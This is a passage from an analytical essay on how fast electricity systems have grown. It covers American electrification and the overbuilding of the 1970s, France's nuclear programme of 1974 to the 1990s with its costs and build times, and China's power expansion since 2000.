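But the response was still small after nine months, which is long enough to bring new wells into production. Output reached a record 14.09 million barrels a day in late November, just 2% above the same week of 2025, according to Report's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026). Drillers had less incentive than the price for immediate delivery suggested, because a company that starts a well today sells its oil months later. In early April that price was about $115 a barrel, but contracts for October delivery had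 averaged only about $76 since the war began, Wethe and Crowley reported in *U.S. shale drillers seen lifting crude output on Hormuz-driven price rally*. They also noted that large corporations had bought many of the small firms that used to respond fastest.

On average, new wells were still profitable at those prices, so a shortage of good sites was probably not the main constraint. Companies feared that prices would fall again before they had earned back their money. *Trump and an oil shock aren't enough for Texan drillers* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a Permian chief executive who said "drill, baby, drill" was a recipe for "economic suicide".

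## Electrification in the United States, 1882 to 1973

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year for half a century, almost the same rate as world oil output, and both stopped growing that fast in 1973. Electricity use began with lighting. In 1882 Thomas Edison opened a power plant on Pearl Street in New York, the first large central station in the United States, meaning a plant that sells electricity to many customers over shared wires. The modern industry started with a 37-megawatt hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls in 1896, according to Visualizing Energy's *United States electricity history in four charts*.

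### Output and capacity

The figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, a series that begins in 1902. They include both power from utilities, which supply the public, and power that factories generated for themselves.

| Period | Electricity use, TWh | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902–1912 | 6.0 to 25.0 | 15.3% | 5 years |
| 1912–1920 | 25.0 to 57.1 | 10.9% | 7 years |
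| 1920–1929 | 57.1 to 117.9 | 8.4% | 9 years |
| 1929–1940 | 117.9 to 181.7 | 4.0% | 18 years |
| 1940–1945 | 181.7 to 275.0 | 8.6% | 8 years |
| 1945–1960 | 275.0 to 848.7 | 7.8% | 9 years |
| 1960–1970 | 848.7 to 1,641.7 | 6.8% | 10 years |

In 1902 the United States used less electricity than a one-gigawatt nuclear plant now produces in a year. From 1920 to 1970 electricity use rose 29-fold, or 6.9% a year, doubling about every ten years. The Depression caused the only long slowdown. Between 1929 and 1932 industrial use fell 23%, but household use rose 22%.

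The government table *Electricity Net Generation*, which excludes most factories' own power plants, shows output rising from 334 TWh in 1950 to 1,864 TWh in 1973, or 7.8% a year. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026), capacity grew slightly faster, from 69 GW in 1950 to 336 GW in 1970, or 8.2% a year. Fossil-fuel plants made up 50 of the 69 GW in 1950, which is hard to reconcile with Visualizing Energy's statement that hydropower dominated new capacity for fifty years after Niagara.

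American energy use from all sources rose only fourfold between 1920 and 2021. Electricity, like solar power today, could grow much faster because it started small and took over work that other sources had been doing.

### How long factories took to change

Much of that work was in factories, which were slow to switch to electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), reports that electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, two decades after Edison's lamp. Only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary on David's work. David estimated that electrification took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

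Steam power had determined the shape of factory buildings. According to History News Network, one huge engine drove the whole production line, and belts carried its motion to machines on several floors around it, all running at the same speed. Owners who bought an electric motor often put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This could save fuel but left the factory largely unchanged.

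The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. An operator could then stop one machine without stopping the others, and the owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The building could be light and single-storey, since it no longer had to support heavy shafts. Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to a new kind of factory organised around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and let each worker produce more.

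Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electric motors. In 1879, the year of Edison's lamp, American factories already had 3.4 million horsepower of engines and waterwheels (Atack and Bateman, *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*). Keeping a working engine was often cheaper than replacing it, and getting the full benefit of motors also required a new building. Electricity had to become plentiful too, and national use rose more than ninefold between 1902 and 1920. Nearly forty years passed between the first central station and the point at which motors drove half of factory machinery, and most of the productivity gains came after that.

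David told this history to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He noted that Edison's lamp was as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were when he wrote. Sceptics objected that electrification and computers have little in common. That is a good reason not to treat forty years as a normal delay, because this delay depended on particular circumstances, such as multi-storey buildings designed around a single engine. A machine that fits into existing workplaces, or is used mainly in new plants, could spread much faster. The objection is weaker against David's broader point that a new machine may do little for productivity until its users reorganise their work around it.

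### The war years, and one very large customer

Electricity use rose 56% between 1940 and 1944, from 182 to 284 TWh, or 11.8% a year. This was the fastest four-year growth since the early 1920s. Industry accounted for 64 of the additional 102 TWh. Use then fell as war production wound down, but in 1945 it was still 51% higher than in 1940.

The utilities' capacity grew by only about a quarter between 1940 and 1945, from roughly 40 to 50 GW, so about half of the growth in electricity output came from using plants more heavily. Weak demand in the 1930s had left spare capacity, and war factories working through the night used power at hours when many plants would otherwise have stood idle. Using existing plants more raises output quickly, but only until the spare capacity runs out.

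In the early 1950s the country also supplied a huge new customer, the government's nuclear programme, which used electricity mainly to enrich uranium. According to the census table, the programme used 0.031 TWh in 1943 and 3.1 TWh in 1945. Its use then rose from 5.5 TWh in 1951 to 60.7 TWh in 1956, or 8.8% of all the electricity in the country. The programme accounted for more than a fifth of the national increase over those five years.

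The power industry's total capacity grew to match, rising by 10.5% a year between 1950 and 1955, faster than in any later five-year period. The enrichment plants avoided the delay David described because the government designed them around electricity from the start and was willing to pay for speed.

### Larger turbines and hotter steam

Wars and weapons explain the fastest years, but growth lasted for decades because electricity kept getting cheaper to make. Most electricity came from steam turbines, in which high-pressure steam spins a shaft by pushing on its blades. Engineers could lower the cost of electricity by building larger turbines and using hotter steam.

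Size saves money because the metal in a boiler or a casing increases more slowly than the volume of steam inside, and because a large plant needs few more operators than a small one. A common engineering rule of thumb is that the cost of such equipment rises with capacity to the power 0.6. Doubling the capacity then multiplies the cost by

2^0.6 ≈ 1.52

so each kilowatt costs about 24% less.

Hotter steam saves fuel. The laws of thermodynamics limit the share of heat that any engine can turn into work to

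1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. If the steam leaves at 30°C, the limit is 47% for steam that enters at 300°C and 63% for steam that enters at 540°C. Actual turbines achieve less, because of friction, leaks and other losses.

*History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (Shubov, 2021) lists a 1.3-megawatt turbine built in 1900, a 13-megawatt one in 1907 and the first gigawatt unit in 1965. Between 1907 and 1965, the capacity of these turbines grew 77-fold and American electricity use grew 81-fold. In both years, the large turbine's capacity equalled about 0.8% of average national demand. The match may be partly luck, since the list is not limited to American machines, but turbine size and demand should grow roughly together. A utility needs enough spare capacity to cover the sudden failure of its largest unit, so it can only use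 a much bigger turbine once its whole system has grown.

Larger and hotter plants lowered costs, lower prices encouraged people to use more electricity, and higher use justified still larger plants. Households used 6% of the country's electricity in 1920 and 28% in 1970. Cheap power was only part of the reason people bought refrigerators and air conditioners, because incomes were rising too. The network also improved, with line losses and unaccounted-for power together falling from 13% of generation in 1950 to 9% in 1970, according to figures in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018).

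The fuel savings were largest at the start. Shubov puts turbine efficiency at 12% in 1900, 30% in 1930 and 42% in 1973. The heat needed for each unit of output therefore fell from 8.3 units in 1900 to 3.3 in 1930 and 2.4 in 1973, a saving of 5 units in the first thirty years and 0.9 in the next forty-three.

By the 1960s, little was left to gain in this way. Ordinary boiler steel weakens at temperatures much above 550°C, and the alloys that withstand the heat cost far more. The average efficiency of American power production rose only from 28% in 1955 to 35% in 2011. Turbines also stopped getting much larger, and the largest today are less than twice the size of the 1965 unit. Utilities could still build more plants, but each new one was no longer much cheaper to run than the last. Then the price of oil quadrupled while oil-fired plants were producing 17% of American electricity.

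### The forecasts of the 1970s

A large power plant can take ten years to build, so a utility must order it for the demand it expects a decade later. By the early 1970s, demand had grown by around 7% a year for most of the industry planners' careers, and they assumed this growth would continue. At that rate, generating capacity would have to double every ten years, reaching about 1,300 GW by 1990. Utilities ordered enough plants to meet this forecast, including many nuclear reactors.

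Generation rose by only 0.3% in 1974. Growth then recovered, but not to its old rate, and averaged 2.5% a year from 1973 to 1988. If generation had grown by 7% a year from 1973, it would have reached about 4,200 TWh in 1985. It reached 2,473 TWh that year and was still slightly below 4,200 TWh in 2007.

Over a ten-year build time such an error becomes very large. If a utility plans for 7% growth and gets 2.5%, the ratio of planned to actual demand after ten years is

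(1.07 / 1.025)^10 ≈ 1.54

so it has ordered enough plants for 54% more demand than it has.

The plants already under construction kept arriving. Capacity grew 46% between 1970 and 1975, while generation grew 25%, so the average capacity factor fell.

| Year | Capacity, GW | Generation, TWh | Capacity factor of all plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 69 | 334 | 55% |
| 1960 | 167 | 759 | 52% |
| 1970 | 336 | 1,535 | 52% |
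| 1975 | 491 | 1,921 | 45% |
| 1980 | 579 | 2,290 | 45% |
| 1990 | 734 | 3,038 | 47% |
| 2000 | 812 | 3,802 | 53% |
| 2005 | 978 | 4,055 | 47% |

If plants had run at their 1970 capacity factor, about 421 GW would have met demand in 1975, but the country had 70 GW more than that. Part of this surplus may be due to air conditioning, which raises demand on hot afternoons more than over the whole year, but the timing suggests mainly overbuilding. The capacity factor did not return to its 1970 level until the late 1990s.

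Utilities cancelled much of their unfinished capacity, including more than a hundred reactors and many coal-fired units, which kept the surplus from becoming far larger. Capacity reached 734 GW in 1990, little more than half of the 1,300 GW or so that 7% growth would have required. It did not approach 1,300 GW until 2026, by which time solar panels, wind turbines and batteries made up more than a quarter of the total.

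Jevons had also started from a steady growth rate, but he used it to argue that the growth could not last. The utilities had less excuse than their customers for missing the change, because they could see in their own plants that efficiency had stopped improving. But nobody had predicted the oil embargo, and a utility that builds too little risks blackouts. Regulators also generally let utilities recover the cost of their plants from customers, plus a return, which made overbuilding seem the safer mistake.

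### Flat demand from 2005 to 2020

Generation grew by 1.9% a year between 1990 and 2005 and then almost stopped growing. Peterson (2026), in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*, describes generation as relatively flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. Demand then began to rise again, but the record set in 2025 was still less than 7% above the 2007 figure. Sales to customers were 3,762 TWh in 2016 and 3,718 TWh in 2020, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The pandemic lowered the 2020 figure, but even in 2019 sales were only 1.3% higher than in 2016.

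Companies kept building through these years, mostly to replace old plants. Between 2005 and 2020, gas, wind and solar capacity grew by 260 GW, or 17 GW a year, while coal and oil capacity fell by 129 GW. Total capacity grew by only 0.9% a year, and the new wind and solar plants usually had lower capacity factors than coal plants can reach.

An earlier lull suggests that the industry can still build quickly after years of slow growth. Capacity rose by only 8 GW a year in the 1990s, then by 33 GW a year from 2000 to 2005, slightly more than the 31 GW a year of the early 1970s. Nearly all of the increase was in gas-fired plants, whose turbines arrive from the factory largely complete. But total capacity was much larger by then, so it grew by only 3.8% a year, compared with 7.9% in the early 1970s.

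Nuclear construction recovered much less easily. Nuclear capacity was 100 GW in 1990 and 97 GW in 2020, and companies added no new reactors for nearly two decades of that period. Experienced crews retired or moved to other work, and suppliers of specialised parts had few orders. The makers of turbines and transformers still had replacement orders, but little reason to build factories for a market that was not growing. A return to 7% growth in total capacity in 2020 would have meant adding 78 GW in the first year, more than twice the average yearly addition from 2000 to 2005.

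## French nuclear power, 1974 to the 1990s

France built most of its reactors while American utilities were cancelling theirs. Its nuclear output rose from 61 TWh in 1980 to 314 TWh in 1990, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. That is growth of 17.8% a year, or a doubling every 4.2 years.

The 1973 oil shock made the programme urgent. France had little coal, oil or gas, and oil-fired plants generated a significant share of its electricity, as the EIA notes. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the programme on television on 6 March 1974, according to Géopolitique de l'électricité's *La survie de l'industrie française de la production d'électricité*. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), received permission to start six reactors of about a gigawatt each in 1974 and seven in 1975, according to a report that year by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament.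 EDF ordered five or six a year in the late 1970s.

### What France built

All 58 reactors were pressurised water reactors, in which water at high pressure carries heat away from the core. EDF ordered them in six series. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) is the source for the construction times below, which run from the start of construction to the first connection to the grid. The costs are averages for each series, calculated from plant-by-plant figures in *Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire* (2012), by the national audit office, the Cour des comptes. They exclude interest and EDF's own engineering costs.

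| Series | Reactors | Size, MW | Construction period | Average construction time | Cost per kW, 2010 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 months | 874 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 months | 1,066 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 months | 1,124 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 months | 1,276 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 months | 1,219 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 1984–1999 | 126 months | 1,442 |

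The time from the decision to commercial service was only a little longer than construction time. The first six CP1 reactors entered commercial service around the end of 1980, less than seven years after Messmer's announcement. France brought 42 reactors into service in the nine years from 1980 to 1988, as many as six in a single year, adding an average of 4.8 GW a year.

The next table adds up the capacity of these reactors, using the auditors' dates, and leaves out a few older ones. The shares are International Energy Agency data from IndexMundi's *France*.

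| Year | Capacity at year-end, GW | Nuclear share of French electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 1980 | 10.9 | 24% |
| 1981 | 16.4 | 38% |
| 1983 | 21.8 | 49% |
| 1985 | 31.5 | 65% |
| 1988 | 48.8 | 71% |
| 1992 | 56.7 | 74% |

The Sénat had expected nuclear power to supply 10% of electricity by about 1980 and 30% by about 1985. The actual shares were more than twice as high, partly because EDF kept ordering reactors after 1975 and partly because total demand grew less than planners expected.

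France had about 55 million people in 1980 and 58 million in 1990, judging by the IAEA figures for total and per-person electricity use. Nuclear output therefore grew by about 440 kWh per person each year. The fastest year was probably 1981, when nuclear power's share of generation rose by 14 percentage points. If total generation grew by 0 to 5% that year, nuclear output rose by roughly 670 to 760 kWh per person.

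For comparison, American electricity use from all sources grew by about 400 kWh per person a year in the 1960s, and China's record solar expansion added about 240 kWh per person in 2025. Worldwide, nuclear generation never grew by more than 40 kWh per person in a year, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Can solar and wind ever match the rollout rates of nuclear power*.

France could add nuclear power this quickly partly because the new reactors were replacing other sources. Nuclear output rose by 253 TWh between 1980 and 1990, but total generation rose by only 162 TWh, or 5.0% a year. Output from fossil-fuel plants fell by 78 TWh, and a drop in hydropower accounted for the rest. France is also a fairly small country. Its reactors added about 0.09 EJ of electricity a year, less than 2% of what oil was adding worldwide in the decade before 1973.

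### Why it was fast

France had done much of the preparation before the oil shock. By 1970 the government had spent more than 100 billion francs (in 1998 money) on civilian nuclear research. That year EDF won a long dispute with the state's Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep building gas-cooled reactors of its own design. EDF preferred the larger American reactors that Westinghouse licensed to foreign builders, and had ordered six of them by 1973. It could copy plants already designed or built in the United States, so its first large series needed little new design work.

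The suppliers were less ready. French makers of nuclear equipment were small and scattered until mergers left Framatome as the main maker of reactors and Alsthom as the main maker of turbines. Framatome had opened two large factories by 1975. The government had promised more than a dozen orders, and a company would hardly have invested on that scale for one or two.

EDF was the only buyer, and it also managed construction. American utilities usually hired outside firms to design and build their plants, often under contracts that paid the firm's costs plus a fee. McCabe, cited by Grubler, studied American plants and found that builders learned less from experience when the utility and the construction firm were more separate. EDF had thousands of engineers and could carry lessons from one site to the next. According to the Cour des comptes, they put 78 million hours into the programme, or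 about 49,000 years of full-time work at 1,600 hours a year.

EDF's engineers had strict orders not to improve the reactors as they went. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF for much of the programme, recalled that the company saved good ideas for the next series, but its rule was "right now, we change nothing". Factories could therefore keep making the same parts, and crews could repeat the same steps. But a single design fault could affect dozens of reactors, and EDF later had to replace the lids of many reactor vessels.

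EDF also put four or six reactors on many of its sites so they could share facilities. At the first three CP1 sites, the second pair of reactors cost 25% to 31% less than the first pair. A small group of state engineers, who moved between the ministries, EDF and the Atomic Energy Commission, made the main decisions among themselves. Protesters had little power to stop a project. Opposition grew between 1975 and 1977, then faded after some demonstrations turned violent and the government kept to its plans.

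EDF paid for most of the work by borrowing. Its debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980 and was close to twice its annual revenue. A private company would have struggled to borrow that much relative to its revenue, but EDF could because it was state-owned, had a monopoly and could count on its customers' payments to repay the loans.

### Why it stopped

French planners, like the American utilities, overestimated how fast electricity demand would grow. In 1973 the government's advisory commission on nuclear power forecast demand of 400 TWh in 1985 and 750 TWh in 2000. Actual demand was about 300 and 430 TWh. By the late 1970s EDF could see that the reactors already under construction would produce more power than the country needed.

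François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 on a promise to halt new reactor orders until the country had held a debate and a referendum. After he won, parliament debated for two days, and in October the National Assembly voted by 331 to 67 to continue the programme. But weak demand led the government to cut the order programme from nine reactors to six in 1982 and 1983, and then to about two a year. An internal review found that demand required no new reactors, but that a few would preserve the industry and its skills. After 1986 EDF ordered only two more.

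The surplus lasted for years. EDF exported around 77 TWh a year, about a fifth of its nuclear output, and promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new homes. Nuclear plants also supplied so much of the country's power that they had to reduce output at night and on weekends. They ran at roughly 80% of capacity, compared with about 90% for reactors elsewhere that ran steadily. Even if the forecasts had been accurate, growth would have slowed sharply once nuclear power had replaced most other sources.

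Rising costs mattered less to the decision. EDF knew each kilowatt of capacity was becoming more expensive, but costs were rising faster in Germany and the United States. It also hoped larger reactors would lower its own costs.

### Whether reactors became more expensive with experience

EDF kept its costs secret until 2000, when the government published its yearly construction spending but not the cost of each reactor. Grubler had to work backwards from the yearly totals. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and then falls, which gave him an estimate of how much of each reactor EDF had paid for in each year. The average cost per kilowatt in year t is then

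c(t) = S(t) / Σ f(i,t) × K(i)

where S(t) is total spending in that year, K(i) is the capacity of reactor i, and f(i,t) is the fraction of that reactor completed during the year. If EDF spent 28 billion francs in a year when it completed work equivalent to 4 GW of reactors, the cost was 7,000 francs per kilowatt.

By this method, costs in 1998 francs rose from about 4,200 per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last reactors. Grubler concluded that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much as the first. He called this "negative learning", meaning that costs rise with experience instead of falling, and suggested it may be inherent in nuclear power, because builders respond to experience by making a complicated machine more complicated.

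The 2012 audit gave the actual cost of each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) showed that the increase was much smaller, and put it at a factor of 1.5 between the first plant, Fessenheim, and the last, Civaux. That comparison somewhat understates the increase, since Chooz, the other N4 plant, cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as Fessenheim. The series averages rose by a factor of 1.65.

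Grubler's early estimates were close to the audited figures, but his late ones were far too high. Few reactors were under construction after 1990, so small errors in timing or in the spending totals had large effects on his estimates. He recognised this and gave only an average for those years. His figures also include interest, which grows with construction time, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. According to the Cour des comptes, interest added €13 billion to a cost of €83 billion for all 58 reactors.

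Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found signs of ordinary learning. In their statistical model, each earlier reactor of the same type lowered the cost per megawatt by about 0.6%, while experience with reactors in general was associated with higher costs. This evidence is weak because they had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. Their appendix also lists several plants with costs that the auditors give for other plants. For example, the second pair at Dampierre has the cost of the first. If the model used those values, the estimate of learning is even less reliable.

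The audited costs of the first plants at the four CP1 sites were all between €1,170 and €1,250 per kilowatt, with no clear trend up or down. In each of the three later series, the first plant was the most expensive. Paluel, the first P4 plant, cost 19% more per kilowatt than Flamanville and 36% more than Saint-Alban, and Chooz cost 31% more than Civaux. Costs therefore rose when a new design was introduced, but not as it was repeated. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, disputes the idea that nuclear costs inherently rise with experience, and the French evidence favors its view. Unlike solar panels, however, reactors did not become steadily cheaper as a design was repeated.

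### Why later reactors took longer

The French programme gives a rough idea of how much of the delay came from physical work. Average construction time rose by 61 months between the CP1 and N4 reactors. The move to 1,300 MW reactors added 13 months, some of which came from the new design rather than extra building work. The P'4 reactors took 12 months longer than the P4 reactors, although they were the same size, and the N4 reactors took 36 months longer still, although they were only slightly larger. Greater size therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the increase.

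Redesign accounted for much of the rest. The Atomic Energy Commission and French manufacturers wanted a reactor free of the Westinghouse licence, and EDF gradually gave up its rule against design changes. The N4 design's new digital control system caused long delays. The two reactors at Chooz took 12 years to achieve their first chain reaction and another three or four to enter commercial service. In 1998 a pipe in one of the new reactors cracked and leaked because of a design flaw. EDF also caused part of the delay deliberately, by spreading its last few orders over more years to keep its crews and suppliers employed.

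Regulation probably played a small part in France's rising costs. Grubler found no case between 1970 and 1999 in which French regulators acted against the wishes of the government, EDF or the Atomic Energy Commission. The auditors list stricter rules among the reasons costs rose, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns cost more to build. But that link was not statistically significant in an ordinary regression on the same data.

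Reactors took longer to build in the United States, an average of 108 months compared with 76 in France. Fewer than 35% of American reactors took less than seven years, compared with 76% of French ones. The French reactors were close copies of American ones, so physical construction can explain little of the difference. American utilities ordered two types of reactor and customised almost every plant. After the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the federal regulator tightened its rules. New rules are particularly costly for a half-built plant, whose owner may have to redesign it and redo finished work. The last American reactor of that period cost seven times as much per megawatt as the first. Researchers mostly blame the stricter rules and the variety of designs, but the effects of the two are hard to separate because each custom design needed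 its own review.

Cost estimates for newer American reactors rose before construction began. In 2003, Westinghouse's AP1000 was expected to cost $2,400 per kilowatt. A few years later, utilities applying for licences estimated between $3,650 and $5,100.

France lost its advantage once it stopped building reactors. In December 2007 EDF began work at Flamanville on a 1,650-megawatt reactor of a new design, the EPR, about 15 years after the manufacturer's last order for a reactor in France. EDF planned to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The safety authority halted work for a few weeks in 2008 because of poor quality control in concrete, welding and steelwork, which points to lost skills more than to new rules. By 2019 EDF's estimate had reached €12.4 billion, and a year later the state auditors put the total at €19.1 billion, including €4.2 billion in financial costs, according to Enerdata's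 *Flamanville-3 nuclear project's cost may rise by €6.7bn (France)*.

Our World in Data's *France opened a flurry of nuclear power plants in the 1980s* dates the opening of the Flamanville EPR to 2024, about 17 years after construction began. The P'4 reactors took seven and a half years on average. If that is roughly how long the physical work on a large reactor takes, more than half of Flamanville's construction time was spent on other things. The share may be somewhat lower because the EPR is larger and needed more physical work, but the 900-megawatt reactors of the 1970s took less than six years with older tools.

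In February 2022 the French government announced six more reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France* lists none under construction. In February 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu compared France's latest energy plan to Messmer's. But Institut Avant-garde (2026) notes that governments in the 1980s could rely on electricity use growing almost by itself. Even with that growth, they built too many reactors. French electricity use grew by 3.4% a year in the 1980s and hardly at all between 2010 and 2017.

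## China's power system since 2000

China generated 1,356 TWh of electricity in 2000, about a third of American output. Its factories ran short of power in the early 2000s, and a serious shortage in 2005 disrupted many companies. The country invested heavily in power plants and power lines, and by 2025 output had reached nearly eight times the 2000 level and more than twice the American total. Growth averaged 8.6% a year over the 25 years, which doubled output about every eight years.

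### Output and capacity

In the table below, output for 2000 and 2010 comes from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Electricity Balance Sheet*. Capacity for 2010 comes from China Energy Portal's *2010 detailed electricity statistics*, and both 2020 figures come from its *2020 electricity & other energy statistics (preliminary)*. The 2025 figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Each growth rate covers the period since the year in the row above.

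| Year | Output, TWh | Growth per year | Doubling time | Capacity, GW | Growth per year | Doubling time | Capacity factor of all plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,356 | | | about 320 | | | 48% |
| 2010 | 4,207 | 12.0% | 6 years | 966 | 11.7% | 6 years | 50% |
| 2020 | 7,624 | 6.1% | 12 years | 2,201 | 8.6% | 8 years | 40% |
| 2025 | 10,575 | 6.8% | 11 years | 3,891 | 12.1% | 6 years | 31% |

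Capacity grew fastest in the years around the shortage, from 443 GW at the end of 2004 to 793 GW at the end of 2008, or 15.7% a year. Industry accounted for 73% of the growth in electricity use between 2000 and 2010, and by 2010 heavy industry alone used 61% of the country's electricity. Some of its steel, cement and aluminium went into new power plants and lines, much as British coal had been used to make iron for engines and rails.

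Demand for electricity slowed before the construction of power plants slowed. In 2015 electricity use fell 1.2% in heavy industry and rose only 1.0% overall, yet generating capacity rose 10.6%, according to China Energy Portal's *2015 detailed electricity statistics*. Since 2020 capacity has again grown about 12% a year, but output has grown just over half as fast because most of the new capacity is solar and wind.

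### What the recent additions produce

China connected 429 GW of new power plants in 2024, according to an analyst at Climate Energy Finance quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, and coal and gas made up 54 GW. In 2025 China added about 550 GW, more than two-fifths of the capacity of the American power system.

The next table converts the 2025 additions into yearly output. The solar and wind additions come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The others are increases net of closures, calculated from the statistics bureau's figures. Each capacity factor is the 2025 average for all Chinese plants of that kind.

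| Source | Added in 2025, GW | Capacity factor | Output of the additions in a full year, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13% | 350 |
| Wind | 119 | 22% | 230 |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 91 | 48% | 390 |
| Hydro | 13 | 38% | 40 |
| Nuclear | 2 | 90% | 13 |

The new solar panels should produce about as much electricity as 45 GW of nuclear reactors. The thermal figure is hypothetical, because thermal output fell by 0.7% in 2025 while thermal capacity grew by 6.3%. The new coal plants mostly replaced output from older ones or stood in reserve. Total output rose by 488 TWh, less than half the table's total.

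Coal plants still matter at the hour of highest demand, which may come after sunset. In February 2026 the China Electricity Council, the industry's association, forecast that the country would add more than 400 GW of generating capacity during the year. It expected only about 100 GW of that to count as effective generating capability, roughly equal to the growth in peak demand (Liao 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*).

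Growth has slowed in 2026. China added 124 GW of solar from January to October (pv magazine, *Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2026), down from 253 GW in the same months of 2025 (pv magazine, *Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2025). Developers had rushed to finish projects before fixed prices for new ones ended in June 2025. At the end of October 2026, total capacity was 4,160 GW, up 10.9% in a year, and wind capacity was 710 GW (WAM, *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts*, 2026). Those totals imply about 70 GW of new wind, the same as a year earlier, and about 75 GW from other sources, probably mostly coal and gas.

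### How China built so much

China has invested around 40% of its national income in most years since 2003, roughly twice the American share. Little of this went directly into electricity. The large power companies spent 742 billion yuan on plants and grids in 2010, about 1.8% of national income. They spent an average of 932 billion a year on plants from 2021 to 2025, and 640 billion on the grid in 2025, according to Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), a machine translation of the Electricity Council's annual report. Together that is a little over 1% of national income, though it leaves out smaller companies and households with rooftop panels. High investment probably helped the power system more indirectly, by building the factories, railways and cities that used the electricity and the heavy industry that supplied the materials.

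The government set goals in five-year plans, but builders often exceeded them. In 2002 the government split the national power company into two grid companies and five large generating groups, all state-owned, and the generating groups competed to build plants. Provincial officials welcomed the construction jobs. In 2020 China set a target of 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030, and it reached the target in 2024 (The Straits Times, *China’s coal power on the rise again in 2026, reversing first-in-a-decade decline*, 2026).

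Chinese factories made nearly all the boilers, turbines, generators and transformers. They produced 142 GW of generating equipment in 2020 and 371 GW in 2025, some of it for export. The 2025 figure excludes solar cells, which the statistics bureau lists separately. A country that relies on a few foreign suppliers would have had to wait for such quantities. Basic materials were also plentiful. In 2025, steel output fell by 4.4% and cement output by 6.9%, even as the country added a record amount of generating capacity.

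Coal builders repeated a few standard unit sizes, mainly 300, 600 and 1,000 MW, at many sites at once. This resembled the French method, but several manufacturers and dozens of construction crews worked in parallel, so a delay at one site did not hold up the others. The thermal plants finished in 2010 totalled 58 GW, equal to about one 600 MW unit every four days. The industry also closed 17 GW of small, inefficient plants that year.

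Much of China's coal, wind and sunlight is in the north and west, while most of its people and factories are in the east. High voltage makes it practical to move electricity between them. A line carrying power P at voltage V needs a current of P/V, and the wire turns some of that power into heat:

loss = (P / V)² × R

where R is the wire's resistance. Raising the voltage from 500 to 800 kilovolts cuts the loss by 61% for the same power and wire. China has completed 24 direct-current lines at 800 kilovolts or more, which can carry 340 GW from west to east, according to Chinascope, citing the People's Daily. In 2025 the grid moved 998 TWh between regions, nearly as much electricity as Japan generates. Average grid losses fell from 6.5% in 2010 to 4.2% in 2025.

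Cheap credit mattered most for plants that cost a lot to build and little to run. On a 20-year loan repaid in equal instalments, a borrower pays about 52% more each year at 8% interest than at 3%. State banks lent readily to state power companies because they expected the government to back the companies. In *中国电力生产行业展望*, a rating agency's outlook for the industry, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) still count easy access to finance among the main reasons these companies should remain financially sound.

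### Build times

The 2010 statistics allow a rough estimate of construction times. If an industry finishes plants at a steady rate, the average time each plant spends under construction is the capacity under construction divided by the capacity finished in a year. For thermal plants this gives

75.7 GW ÷ 58.3 GW a year ≈ 1.3 years

The same calculation gives 4 years for hydropower and about 7 months for wind. The thermal result is probably too low, since a large coal unit typically takes about two years to build after permits and equipment orders.

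A solar farm usually takes less than a year to build, and often only a few months, because crews can work on many rows of panels at once. Developers connected 62 GW in November and December 2025, although many of those projects must have begun earlier in the year.

A long transmission line takes about two to three years to build. Construction of the 2,200-kilometre line from Hami, in the far west, to Zhengzhou began in May 2012, and the line was carrying power by January 2014. Planning and approval can add a year or more. A solar farm can therefore be ready well before the line meant to carry its power, unless planners start the line first.

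### Idle plants, pollution and debt

Much of the overbuilding has shown up as lower use of coal plants. Their average capacity factor fell from 60% in 2011 to 52% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 32% by 2035, according to MarineLink's *China's Appetite for Coal Wanes*. If thermal plants had run as many hours in 2025 as they did in 2010, China could have produced the same thermal output with about 235 GW less capacity.

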